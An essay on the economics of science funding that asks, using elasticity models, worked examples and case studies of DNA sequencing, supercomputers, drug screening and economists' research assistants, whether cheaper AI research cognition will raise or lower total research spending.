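# Whether Cheaper Research Cognition Raises or Lowers Total Spending on Science

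## The question, and the economics needed to answer it

Scientific research needs people, instruments, materials, buildings and a great deal of thinking. This thinking, or research cognition, covers reading earlier work, forming hypotheses, designing studies, writing code, analysing data, proving theorems and writing up results. For most of the history of science only trained people could do it, so it cost roughly what their time cost. AI systems now do a growing part of it for far less.

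Cheaper research cognition could lower or raise total spending on science. A drug company that can find the same drug candidates for half the money might keep the savings. It might also start work on diseases it used to ignore because the search cost too much, and end up spending more on research than before. Similarly, the software might do its employees' jobs, or it might turn up so many leads that the company needs more people to follow them. Economists have studied such choices since the nineteenth century, beginning with coal, and their tools apply to research with few changes.

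### Four quantities

Arguments about AI and science budgets often confuse four quantities. The amount of research done is how many questions scientists investigate, and how thoroughly. It has no natural unit, and counts of papers, patents or clinical trials measure it poorly. Spending on AI research labour is what laboratories pay, in subscriptions or computing bills, for research cognition done by AI systems. Spending on human researchers is mostly wages. Total research spending includes spending on both AI and human researchers, plus everything else, such as experiments, equipment and buildings.

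News reports usually cover spending on AI rather than total spending on research. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number that companies used grew by 450%. Together those figures imply a bill about 2.75 times as large. But they cover all kinds of business, and even a research department's total spending can fall while its AI bill rises, if AI replaces enough salaries. Outsiders can rarely check whether this has happened. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists how AI companies divide their research money between people, data and computing as one of the biggest unknowns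 in the subject.

A rise in total research spending wouldn't show that cheaper cognition caused it, because total spending nearly always rises. In current dollars, American research spending has fallen in only two years since 1953 (2002 and 2009, both times by less than 1%). Inflation and economic growth push it up whatever happens to the price of research cognition. The useful comparison is therefore with the spending that would have occurred had research cognition stayed expensive, which nobody observes directly.

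### Who pays for research

Companies fund most research and development in the United States. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, publishes the official count. Its *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) gives an estimate of $993 billion for 2024, or $792 billion in 2017 dollars, which adjust for inflation. Of that $792 billion, business supplied $592 billion (about 75%) and the federal government $148 billion (about 19%). Universities, charities, and state and local governments supplied the rest.

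Two thirds of the total went to experimental development, which turns knowledge into products and processes, and only about 15% went to basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in view. Donovan (2026) writes in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* that companies provide a third of basic research funding, up from 19% in 2000, but mostly pay for early-stage work close to their own business.

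Who pays for research matters because firms and legislatures respond to prices differently. A firm funds research in the hope of profit, so when research gets cheaper, projects that would have lost money start to look worthwhile. A legislature votes a sum, and if it leaves that sum alone, cheaper research means more research for the same money. Federal research funding, in 2017 dollars, fell from $142 billion in 2009 to $120 billion in 2016, then rose to $148 billion by 2024, and the price of research can't easily explain those changes. A country's overall response is the average of its funders' responses, weighted by how much each spends, and business does three quarters of the spending in the United States.

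A small change in measured total spending may also be an artefact of reporting. In the NCSES survey for 2023, some firms stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of research and development, and the national figure was meaningfully lower than earlier reports had implied.

### How fast the price of AI work is falling

The best current estimate is that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold per year. It comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye found the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date on five benchmarks (fixed tests) covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months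 later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls fastest just after a level of performance first becomes available, at about 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the full measurements, which begin in 2023.

The rate depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. The rate depends even more on the unit of work, which makes the 13-fold figure hard to apply to research. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) assembled about 21,000 posted prices for some 3,200 models and adjusted them for quality. The resulting index roughly halves each year. But the price buyers pay per completed task has stopped falling, because newer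 "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, and their token use has grown faster than the price per token has dropped.

These results can both be true. Roodman and Bye hold performance fixed and look for the cheapest model that reaches it, so their figure applies to a buyer who is content with last year's quality and shops around. A laboratory that moves to each new model may see little change in its bill per task, and probably gets better work for the money. Unlike an exam question, a research project also requires obtaining data and finding out whether the answer is right. The 13-fold figure therefore measures how fast one ingredient of research is getting cheaper for buyers who take the saving.

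### Jevons and the coal question

The economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, when many people in Britain feared that the country would run short of coal. He argued that more efficient engines would increase coal consumption, although some experts hoped they would stretch the supply. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* quotes his example of the iron trade. A blast furnace that needs less coal for each ton of iron earns a higher profit, which attracts new capital. More iron reaches the market, its price falls, and buyers want more of it. In the end, the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Something similar had already happened with steam engines. James Watt's engine used far less coal than Thomas Newcomen's for the same work, and national coal consumption soared after its arrival. Missemer (2012) observes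 that later readers know the book almost entirely for this idea, although Jevons also made other points about resource depletion.

Economists now call it a Jevons effect when a fall in the cost of using something raises its use so much that total consumption of it, or total spending on it, goes up. A weaker response is far more common. Suppose a new engine needs half as much fuel per mile, and its owner responds by driving 40% further. Fuel use falls to 70% of its old level instead of the expected 50%. The extra driving cancels 20 points of the expected 50-point saving, which economists call a rebound of 40%. The Jevons effect is a rebound of more than 100%, which in this example would require the owner to drive more than twice as far as before.

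Jevons's outcome is therefore possible but not guaranteed. In studies of single energy markets, the rebound is usually below 100%. Farming is the classic counterexample. Food became much cheaper to grow, but people did not want to eat proportionally more, and farming's share of American jobs fell from 40% in 1900 to under 2% in 2024.

In the analogy between coal and science, research corresponds to the iron, the thing people want, and money corresponds to the coal, the scarce thing that each unit now needs less of. A Jevons effect for science would mean that research gets cheaper per unit but total spending on it rises. Rogelberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, described rising AI bills as "Jevons paradox in action", but Slok was talking about spending on AI alone. AI spending can rise this way while total research spending falls.

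### Two rules

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one percent change in another, with everything else fixed. The answer here depends mainly on two elasticities. The demand elasticity of research, written ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity of research that funders buy when its unit cost falls by one percent. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily one research input replaces another. If AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to laboratory equipment and laboratories respond by using about 5% more AI per piece of equipment, σ is 0.5. For budgeting purposes, the two inputs are complements if σ is below 1, meaning that AI's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, and substitutes if σ is above 1, meaning that its share grows.

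Whether total spending rises or falls as research gets cheaper depends only on ε. Let c be the unit cost of research and Q the quantity, so that spending is c × Q. If ε is constant, Q is proportional to c^(−ε), and spending is proportional to c^(1−ε). When c falls, spending rises if ε is above 1, falls if ε is below 1, and stays the same if ε is exactly 1, as with a legislature that never changes its research budget. For example, if research gets one percent cheaper, funders buy ε percent more of it, and spending changes by about ε − 1 percent.

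The rule for any other input also needs σ and a research production function, an equation that relates new knowledge to the inputs used to make it. A common choice keeps σ the same at all prices. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this form for AI companies, with computing for experiments and cognitive labour as the two inputs. Under such a function, a laboratory that minimises its costs uses other inputs, per unit of research, in proportion to c^σ. As cheap AI lowers c, each project uses less of every other input, but the number of projects rises in proportion to c^(−ε). Total use of another input is therefore proportional to c^(σ−ε), so as c falls, spending on that input, human researchers included, rises only if ε exceeds the σ between it and AI.

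Economists call the two forces the substitution effect and the size effect. Bröcker and Requate (2022), in *Substitution and size effect for factor demand revisited*, note that when an input's price changes, both effects push the use of that input in the same direction, but the use of another input can rise or fall. Researchers therefore cannot tell from theory alone whether AI is good for their employment.

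*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) states a similar condition in words for occupations generally: cheaper technology expands demand for an occupation when customers respond strongly to price and the technology is a poor substitute for the worker. Those two conditions together are sufficient, but the rule is a little less strict. With σ at 0.5, an ε of 0.75 is enough to raise spending on the other input, even though total spending falls.

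σ varies among human researchers, however. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* assumes an AI that substitutes perfectly for human AI researchers, so its model adds human and machine labour together. The σ between the two is then infinite, and no value of ε can exceed it; at a fixed wage, an AI that costs less than the researchers takes all the work. The σ between cognition and experimental computing could be well below 1, so the same fall in price could eliminate those researchers' jobs while increasing the use of experimental computing. In most sciences, people do several jobs, only some of which AI can yet take over, and their σ lies somewhere between these extremes.

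### A worked example

Suppose research cognition makes up 60% of the cost of research and everything else 40%. The price of cognition falls tenfold, other prices stay where they are, and σ between cognition and the rest is 0.5. With that σ, the formula for unit cost takes the square root of each relative price, weights it by its share of cost, adds the results and squares the sum:

0.6 × √0.1 + 0.4 × √1 ≈ 0.590, and 0.590² ≈ 0.348.

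Unit cost falls to about 35% of its old level. It would have fallen only to 46% if laboratories had kept using inputs in the old proportions. The rest of the saving comes from using more of the cheaper cognition and less of everything else per project.

The effect on research and spending depends on ε. If ε is 0.5, research grows by a factor of 0.348^(−0.5), about 1.7, and spending falls to 0.348 × 1.7, or 59% of its original level. If ε is 1.5, research grows by a factor of about 4.9 and spending rises to 170% of its original level. The table adds some other combinations, starting from a budget of 100.

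| ε | σ | Research done | Total spending | Of which cognition | Of which everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price fall | | 1.0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 59 | 19 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 77 | 25 | 52 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 100 | 32 | 68 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 170 | 55 | 115 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 16.2 | 253 | 237 | 16 |

The amount of research grows in every row, including the two where the budget shrinks. A large increase in new results is therefore evidence only that ε is above zero, which few people doubt, and not that science spending will rise.

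The two rules can also give opposite results. With ε at 0.75 and σ at 0.5, total spending drops by almost a quarter while spending on everything else rises by 30%. In the last row, the total grows two and a half times, but spending on everything else falls by more than half because AI is a good substitute for it.

Most of the original 60 in the cognition column was salaries, and after the price fall much of what remains there pays for computing. The salary of a researcher who spent her days reading papers and writing analysis code came from that column. Growth in the last column helps her only if she can move to work it funds, such as running the experiments needed to test the extra hypotheses.

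The σ of 0.5 also sets a floor on unit cost. If cognition became free, unit cost would still be 16% of its starting level, because experiments and equipment would cost as much as before. They are a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however cheap the others become, so each further fall in the price of AI helps research less than the one before.

At Roodman and Bye's pace, a tenfold fall in the price of AI takes about eleven months. On Zhu's quality-adjusted index it takes a little over three years, and on his count per completed task no such fall is happening. The example also holds other prices constant, which makes hiring look easier than it would be. Training a scientist takes years, so a sudden rise in demand for researchers would first raise their pay, and spending on them could grow for some time without adding many researchers. ε and σ may also not stay constant across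 so large a change in price. Economists have measured ε mainly from small changes in the cost of research to firms, and estimates of σ for AI research disagree.

### Three views

Those who expect total spending to rise think there are many valuable questions the world could not afford to study, so ε is above 1 and cheap cognition will lead funders to employ researchers on more projects. Those who expect it to fall think funders want only a limited amount of research, and that AI can replace researchers well enough for funders to get that research with a smaller budget and fewer people. Others mainly expect the money to be spent differently. They think cognition will become a minor cost, and that experiments, equipment and checking results will take up most of the budget, whatever its size.

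## The view that cheaper research raises total spending

People who expect total research spending to rise point to the studies that nobody carries out. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) argues that academic research has been so slow and expensive that nobody can justify spending time and money on many promising directions when safer projects are available. In vibe researching, a scientist supplies the question and the judgement, while AI agents (programs that work through long tasks with software tools) search the literature, write code, analyse data and draft the paper.

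When ideas take much less time and money to investigate, more of them are worth pursuing. A researcher can spend an afternoon testing a side hypothesis that she would once have considered interesting but not worth the effort. Exploratory work that would have occupied a student for a semester takes about a week. More people can also do research. A professor at a teaching university with no doctoral students can give AI agents work that used to need a small team, and a scientist who is not fluent in English can read and write English papers without paying for an editing service.

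Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, made the same argument about office work in December 2025. In *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work*, he writes that people weighing a return on investment focus too much on the return, and that cutting the cost of the investment is the bigger opportunity. His example is a ten-person firm that never had its own app because building and maintaining one would have taken several people. Now a single employee can have a prototype working in days. Levie expects demand for many kinds of work to grow 10- or 100-fold, and most future AI use to go to things nobody does today, including "the medical research that wouldn't have been discovered". Replying to Levie in *The Efficiency Paradox*, Osmani suggests that the world may have been under-investing in knowledge work because it cost too much.

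Levie thinks people will keep their jobs, since agents need supervision and someone has to turn their separate tasks into a useful result. He points to marketing, where technology made the work far more efficient while American employment grew from a few hundred thousand in the 1970s to the low millions (a rough estimate he got from an AI system). The computer scientist Cal Newport hopes the effect will hold for jobs, but he warns about side effects. Email and chat made messages so easy to send that they now interrupt the average knowledge worker once every two minutes, an example of how use can grow well past the point where it helps.

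### From more projects to more money

Levie predicts more research, as do Feng and Liu, but none of them predicts that total research spending will rise. More research only requires ε to be above zero. Higher total spending is a much stronger claim because it requires ε to be above 1.

Feng and Liu cite Agent Laboratory, a system that takes a person's idea and does the rest of the project. Its developers reported an 84% reduction in cost. If all studies became 84% cheaper, scientists would have to run more than six times as many before total spending rose. Levie's tenfold growth in demand would be enough, but it is a forecast. Feng and Liu also cite The AI Scientist, which wrote machine-learning papers for about $15 each, so a hundred extra papers would add $1,500 to spending. Both are early systems that worked mainly on computer experiments, and many of The AI Scientist's experiments failed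 because of coding errors.

Whether demand can grow that much depends on how many more projects funders would pay for if research were cheaper. Suppose that all projects cost the same and that a funder pays for every project worth more to it than the cost. If halving the cost more than doubles the number of projects funded, ε is above 1. The optimists' view therefore requires many projects that are worth somewhat less to a funder than they cost today. If there are instead a few excellent ideas, which scientists already study, and a great many nearly worthless ones, cheaper research will mostly save money.

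New results can add to the stock of possible projects. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, give the example of biologists who studied heat-loving bacteria in Yellowstone National Park. Their work led to the gene-copying technique that the biotechnology industry now depends on, and that technique led to a huge number of projects nobody could have proposed before. Discoveries can also use up the easy opportunities and make later ones more expensive, and Jones and Summers consider it unsettled which effect is larger.

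### What society gains from research

The same chapter contains the best-known recent estimate of how much research is worth to society as a whole. Jones and Summers imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. The country saves a year of research spending, which has averaged about 2.7% of national income. In exchange, it reaches every later level of productivity a year late. Income per person grows by about 1.8% a year, so Americans are about 1.8% poorer in every later year than they would have been. With future income discounted at 5% a year, that permanent loss is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36% of one year's income. The ratio of benefit to cost is therefore

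(0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 ≈ 13.3,

or about $13 of benefit for each dollar of research. Failed projects are already in the cost, and the growth figure nets out cases where one firm merely takes customers from another.

The main weakness is that the calculation credits formal research with all productivity growth. Jones and Summers try several corrections. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, the ratio falls to 4.9. Counting the new machines and buildings needed to put ideas to use as part of the cost lowers it to between 4.0 and 5.3. Including longer lives, benefits to other countries and growth that official statistics miss raises it, in some versions past 20. Jones and Summers settle on about 5 as a conservative figure and find it difficult to get below 4. If half of productivity growth comes from people getting better at their jobs instead of from research, these ratios halve, but research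 still pays for itself.

These are averages over all research, but cheaper cognition would lead to additional projects, which might be worse than existing ones. Using a standard growth model, Jones and Summers estimate that an extra dollar spent on research yields between $3.70 and $11.40 in benefits, depending on how quickly returns to extra effort diminish. At the low end, doubling research effort raises its immediate output by only 17%. They also doubt that funders can tell good projects from bad ones in advance. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first ratings of start-ups barely predicted which would make money. If funders choose that poorly, the projects they reject may be about as good as the ones they accept.

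So there is probably a great deal of worthwhile research that nobody does. Firms may still not pay for it when it gets cheaper, because most of the benefit goes to customers, imitators and later inventors. Suppose a project costs $1 million and would be worth $5 million to society but only $800,000 to the firm considering it. The firm turns it down. If cheap cognition lowers the cost to $700,000, the firm goes ahead and society gets its $5 million. The firm would have made the same decisions if society had stood to gain $50 million, because it compares the cost only with its own $800,000. For business research, then, ε depends on how many projects are nearly profitable, and a high social return is weak evidence of that. Economists estimate it mainly from how firms respond to tax relief.

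A government can act on the social return to research, and cheaper research raises that return per dollar, but it was already high. Zvi Griliches found in 1958 that hybrid corn research produced at least $7 of benefit per dollar, and economists have reported large social returns ever since. American research spending has still averaged only 2.7% of national income. Large returns have evidently not been enough to persuade voters and legislatures to fund the worthwhile research that remains undone.

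### DNA sequencing

Several research inputs have already become much cheaper, and their histories are a better guide to what funders do. The clearest example is DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in a genome. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* republishes figures from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the American agency that funds much of this work. Sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and costs about $500 now, a roughly 190,000-fold drop. Much of the drop came after 2008, when laboratories switched to a new generation of machines.

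The price covers only part of a study. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the figures include labour, chemicals and machines but leave out computer equipment, project management and most of the data analysis. Since 2008 NHGRI has also assumed that scientists can compare each new genome with an existing reference, which makes the job easier than it was in 2001.

Spending on sequencing rose even as the price fell. The Human Genome Project, which produced the first reference genome, cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars over 13 years, or around half a billion a year in today's money, and that paid for much besides sequencing. Illumina, the leading maker of sequencing machines, now sells sequencing products and services at a rate of about $4.2 billion a year, according to quarterly figures in *ILMN Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). If those two amounts approximate total spending then and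 now, spending grew about eightfold while the price fell 190,000-fold, which implies an ε of roughly 1.2. This estimate is very rough, because other laboratories also sequenced DNA in the 1990s and Illumina has competitors today, but it suggests that the fall in price produced a fairly modest Jevons effect.

In the second quarter of 2026, the amount of DNA read on Illumina's larger connected machines was more than 30% higher than a year earlier, while revenue from chemicals and other supplies for those machines rose by 5%. Customers paid about a fifth less per unit but spent more in total, which again gives an ε of about 1.2.

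But the growth came from medicine. Outside China, hospitals and diagnostic companies spent 15% more on sequencing supplies than a year earlier, while research customers spent 7% less. Illumina says researchers are cautious because their funding is uncertain, and it expects their spending to fall over 2026. Nine months earlier, in its *ILMN Q3 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2025), Illumina had praised the "strength and elasticity of sequencing demand", although Illumina (2025) reported flat revenue for the same quarter. Cancer tests bring new money to sequencing, usually from insurers, whereas a biologist with a fixed grant can run more samples when the price falls but cannot spend more in total.

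Cheap sequencing has also made new kinds of research possible, which fits Levie's argument. Illumina is building the Billion Cell Atlas, a dataset of how cells respond when scientists alter their genes, partly so that drug companies can train AI models on it. The project would have been too expensive to attempt at 2001 prices. By July 2026, Illumina had delivered data on more than 300 million cells and signed up six drug-industry partners.

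The price of sequencing caused only part of this growth. Incomes also rose, insurers began to cover genetic tests, and governments chose to fund genomics. Expected demand also helped lower the price, because manufacturers who anticipated a large market invested in better machines. And money spent on sequencing may have come from other parts of laboratory budgets, so growth in this one item does not establish that total research spending grew.

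### Computing

Computing has become cheaper for longer and by more, largely because the number of components on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Levie uses computers as his main historical example. Early mainframes numbered in the hundreds, the smaller minicomputers that followed in the tens of thousands, and early personal computers in the millions, so the number of machines grew about a hundredfold with each generation. But spending grows only if the number of machines rises faster than their price falls, and Levie gives no prices. The buyers in his example were also mostly businesses and households.

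Leading supercomputers are a more useful comparison for science. In 1977 the National Center for Atmospheric Research, an American weather and climate laboratory, paid about $8.9 million for a Cray-1, which could do at most 160 million calculations a second. In 2022 Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened Frontier, which cost about $600 million and could do more than a billion billion calculations a second. The price of a calculation fell about 100-million-fold, even before adjusting for inflation, while the price of the machine rose about fourteenfold after inflation. As with sequencing, scientists used nearly all of the improvement to do more computing, and governments also increased the budget.

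Faster computers have produced valuable results. They are among the main reasons weather forecasts have gained roughly one day of useful range per decade, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, would have been impossible on older hardware. But governments also buy supercomputers for prestige and national security, and two flagship machines may not be typical of scientific computing, most of which happens on smaller machines and rented servers. Its cost is scattered across equipment budgets, salaries and cloud contracts. Nobody can easily tell how much of the growth was new money for science and how much replaced other work, such as physical experiments that simulations made unnecessary.

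### Compound screening

In drug discovery, cheaper inputs did not make the final product cheaper. Drug companies look for new medicines partly by testing large collections of chemical compounds for an effect on a molecule involved in a disease. Robots made this much faster. Jack Scannell and colleagues, whose 2012 paper started the modern debate, estimated that the cost of testing a compound collection had fallen about tenfold since the mid-1990s. Gene sequencing, computer-aided drug design and methods for finding the shapes of proteins also improved greatly.

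Meanwhile, research spending per new drug rose sharply. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an update for the OECD, Scannell reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. Scannell and his colleagues called the trend Eroom's law, a reference to Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

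Regulators continued to approve about 20 to 30 drugs a year until around 2010, so total research spending must have grown by something like a hundredfold. This growth was not a Jevons effect, despite the resemblance, because a Jevons effect requires the thing people want to get cheaper, and approved drugs became a hundred times more expensive. On a naive reading, the figures even count against the optimists. If companies bought about the same number of new drugs despite a hundredfold increase in cost, ε is close to zero, and a fall in the cost of a drug would reduce total spending.

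The naive reading isn't reliable either, because companies' willingness to pay changed too. For decades, growing profits covered the rising cost of research. In the early 1960s the industry's profit was about twice its research spending, but by the time of Scannell's update it was spending more on research than it made in profit. Over the same period patients became richer, insurance spread and regulators asked for more evidence of safety and effectiveness. With so many changes, we can't isolate how spending responded to price.

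It does show how research can stay expensive even when one of its inputs is cheap. Scannell attributes this largely to the success of older drugs. When a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell generic copies, often for about a tenth of the price. Generics filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now fill more than 90%. A new drug for a disease with good generics has to beat those cheap, effective treatments, so companies turn to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed.

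Those diseases tend to lack good laboratory models (the animals, cell cultures or computer simulations that companies use to predict whether a drug will work in people). With a poor model, screening a hundred times as many compounds mostly produces more compounds that fail in patients. Around 1,500 cancer drug candidates were in human trials in 2018. According to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered the models used to select them inadequate.

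Approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, and research productivity has recovered a little, though by much less than it fell earlier. Many of the new drugs treat rare diseases, so each has fewer potential patients. Scannell attributes part of the improvement to modern genetics, which now lets scientists identify patients whose illness has a simple genetic cause and build models that predict well for those illnesses. Cheap screening mainly increased the number of drug candidates, but cheap sequencing helped where it improved the choice among them.

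Scannell also describes a case of unmet demand that lower prices may not satisfy. Better disease models would help the whole industry. But once a model has led one company to a promising way of treating a disease and early trials have publicly confirmed it, competitors can pursue the same approach without having paid for the model. Companies therefore spend too little on models and perhaps too much on new chemicals, which they can patent. Even if AI makes both cheaper, companies would still have more reason to spend the savings on chemicals.

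### Company bills for AI

Optimists can also point to businesses, which are spending more on AI as its price falls. Rogelberg cites an index from the data company Silicon Data in which spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, although the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Analysts at Bain attribute the higher bills to firms continually moving to newer models, and to agents taking on harder tasks and using more tokens per request.

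This is good evidence that demand for AI responds strongly to its price, but weak evidence about research, because the figures cover all kinds of business and AI spending can rise while a research budget shrinks. Even a research group may spend some of its computing budget on things other than research cognition. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, says that computing costs his team far more than its employees do, but such a team also needs computers to run its experiments.

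Torsten Slok of Apollo, who sees a Jevons effect in these bills, thinks employment can grow too. The number of radiologists in the United States has risen by 10% in ten years, despite predictions that AI would replace them, and call-centre employment in the Philippines has almost doubled. But AI couldn't do much of either job for most of that decade, and both industries had other reasons to grow. Bain expects companies eventually to spend 70% of their operating budgets on people and 30% on tokens. A company that now spends almost nothing on tokens would have to increase its whole budget by about 43% to reach that split without cutting its wage bill.

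## The view that AI replaces researchers and lowers spending

A research grant mostly buys people's time, so a machine that does their work could save most of the grant. Lemire (2026), in *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming*, explains the idea with an imaginary professor called Alice. Alice used to propose a feasible and interesting research programme, win funding for perhaps five years, and hire mostly graduate students to carry it out. Now, if her plan is good, it will also work as a prompt for an AI system, which can do the research without the students.

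Lemire, an expert on software performance, took this account of science funding from *The Collapse of the Proof Economy*, a talk by the Danish algorithms professor Thore Husfeldt. Lemire predicts from it that individuals and small teams will make more of the significant discoveries, and that access to the best AI will matter far more than money to fund many students.

The argument fits mathematics best, because a proof needs no laboratory. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) borrows the term "proof scarcity" from the mathematician Terence Tao. Proofs of hard results used to be rare and laborious, and journals, careers and PhD programmes developed around rewarding them. AI has since helped to settle several famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and it can also do students' work. In *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, Haggstrom quotes Timothy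 Gowers on a result that ChatGPT found in under two hours. Gowers thought it would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis, although it relied heavily on the ideas of an MIT student, Isaac Rajagopal.

Something similar is happening in computer science. Willison (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who sometimes used to ask a student to run a short experiment to see whether an idea was worth pursuing. He now gets that first answer from an AI coding agent and a few days of computing time.

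### What a funder could save

Suppose Alice's grant is $1 million, of which $700,000 supports four students, and AI can do the students' work for $50,000. The project now costs $350,000. A funder that wants only this project saves 65% of its money. To keep spending $1 million, it would need to find nearly three projects in total as good as Alice's. To keep five people in research, it would need five such projects, each with its own professor, and would spend $1.75 million. Spending holds steady if the demand elasticity ε is 1, but the number of researchers holds steady only if ε is about 1.5.

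The case for lower spending is strongest if good plans are scarce. An AI that can carry out any plan doesn't give the funder five researchers who can plan like Alice, and the four students may not be ready to replace her. But AI may also make plans less scarce. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that scientists exploring new directions often ask it what to investigate.

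Lemire's comparison with the tractor works only if demand for research is about as limited as demand for food. He concedes that there could be more human researchers if demand for research grows, though he thinks their research would then have to be much broader. He makes predictions about the size of teams but none about total budgets.

He also thinks that hiring many graduate students, a practice he dates to about the 1970s, has produced less new knowledge than the system before it. He gives no measure of this, but a funder who agreed would have another reason to stop paying for large groups. In *Research is not being disrupted* (2026), Lemire defines research as being creative, trying new things and asking new questions. On that definition, AI threatens people who carry out someone else's plan much more than it threatens people who make plans.

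One objection is that AI can't yet carry out a plan unattended. Liao and colleagues found that after about a third of their requests, scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the output, and they did so more often when the task needed more expertise. Alice may therefore still want someone who understands the field to check the work. But this is fairly weak evidence against Lemire. The other two thirds of requests needed no follow-up, reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and all three authors work for OpenAI or are paid by it.

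### How cheaper work can raise the demand for assistants

Even an AI that saves an assistant time on every task can increase the demand for assistants, if researchers respond by attempting more. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, describes this with a model of how economists plan a paper. A team chooses the project scope x, which is how much data, analysis and testing the study takes on. If each unit of scope takes e hours of an assistant's time, the assistant works

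h = e × x

hours in total. AI lowers e, because an assistant with a language model cleans data and writes code faster. It also makes each additional test cheaper, so the team chooses a larger x. Total hours rise only if scope grows proportionally more than the hours per unit fall. If e halves, x has to more than double.

In Fourie's model, scope brings a benefit of B × log(1 + x), so each additional test is worth less than the one before. The team pays c × x for routine work and j × x² / 2n for judgement, where n is the number of authors. Judgement becomes harder as the project grows, but more authors can share it. AI lowers c and leaves j alone. For a given number of authors, the team does best to expand the study until the benefit of a little more scope equals its cost:

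B / (1 + x) = c + jx / n.

The table shows an example where B = 10, j/n = 0.1, and assistant hours per unit of scope fall in proportion to c.

| Cost of routine work per unit of scope (c) | Scope the team chooses (x) | Assistant hours (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 2.6 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 75 |

When the cost of routine work halves, assistants work about a third more hours. When it falls to a tenth, they work a quarter fewer hours than at the start, even though the study is more than seven times as large. By then the authors' own judgement limits the size of the study, so cheaper routine work can't expand it much further. Different numbers would change the point at which hours start to fall, but assistants could plausibly gain work in the first years of cheap AI and lose it later. Evidence from those first years may therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

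Using AI to polish the prose after the analysis is finished should not lead a team to choose a bigger study or hire differently, because it saves the same amount whichever study the team chooses.

### Evidence from 56,585 economics papers

Economists usually thank their research assistants in a paper's acknowledgements, and some now also disclose that they used AI. Fourie collected 56,585 working papers from 24 series, covering January 2015 to October 2026. Universities, central banks and research institutes run 23 of the series, and the other is an open preprint collection. His main analysis compares papers by the same economist, so that lasting differences between economists in funding, or in the habit of thanking people, don't distort the result. It uses about 7,200 papers issued since the start of 2023, 468 of which disclose AI use.

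Papers that disclose AI use credit 0.548 more named assistants than the same economist's other papers. Papers without a disclosure credit 0.83 on average, so the difference is about two thirds of the usual number. Disclosing papers are also about five pages, or a tenth, longer. About seven tenths of the extra length is in appendices, where economists put additional tests and documentation.

The type of AI use matters as the model predicts. Papers that report using AI for research operations, such as coding, data work or analysis, credit 0.679 more assistants than the same economist's other papers, while those that report using it only for writing credit no more. This counts against the simple explanation that careful authors both thank more people and disclose more AI use, since the writing-only papers should then credit more assistants too. However, the comparison includes only 68 writing-only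 papers, against 361 that report operational use.

The overall share of papers crediting an assistant hasn't collapsed either. In the institutional series, it stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in six. There is also no sign yet of Lemire's solo authors. Papers that disclose AI use have slightly more authors than others, although the difference isn't statistically reliable once Fourie allows for the number of outcomes he tested. Economics is a demanding test of the view that AI complements assistants, because language models can do so much of an economics assistant's job.

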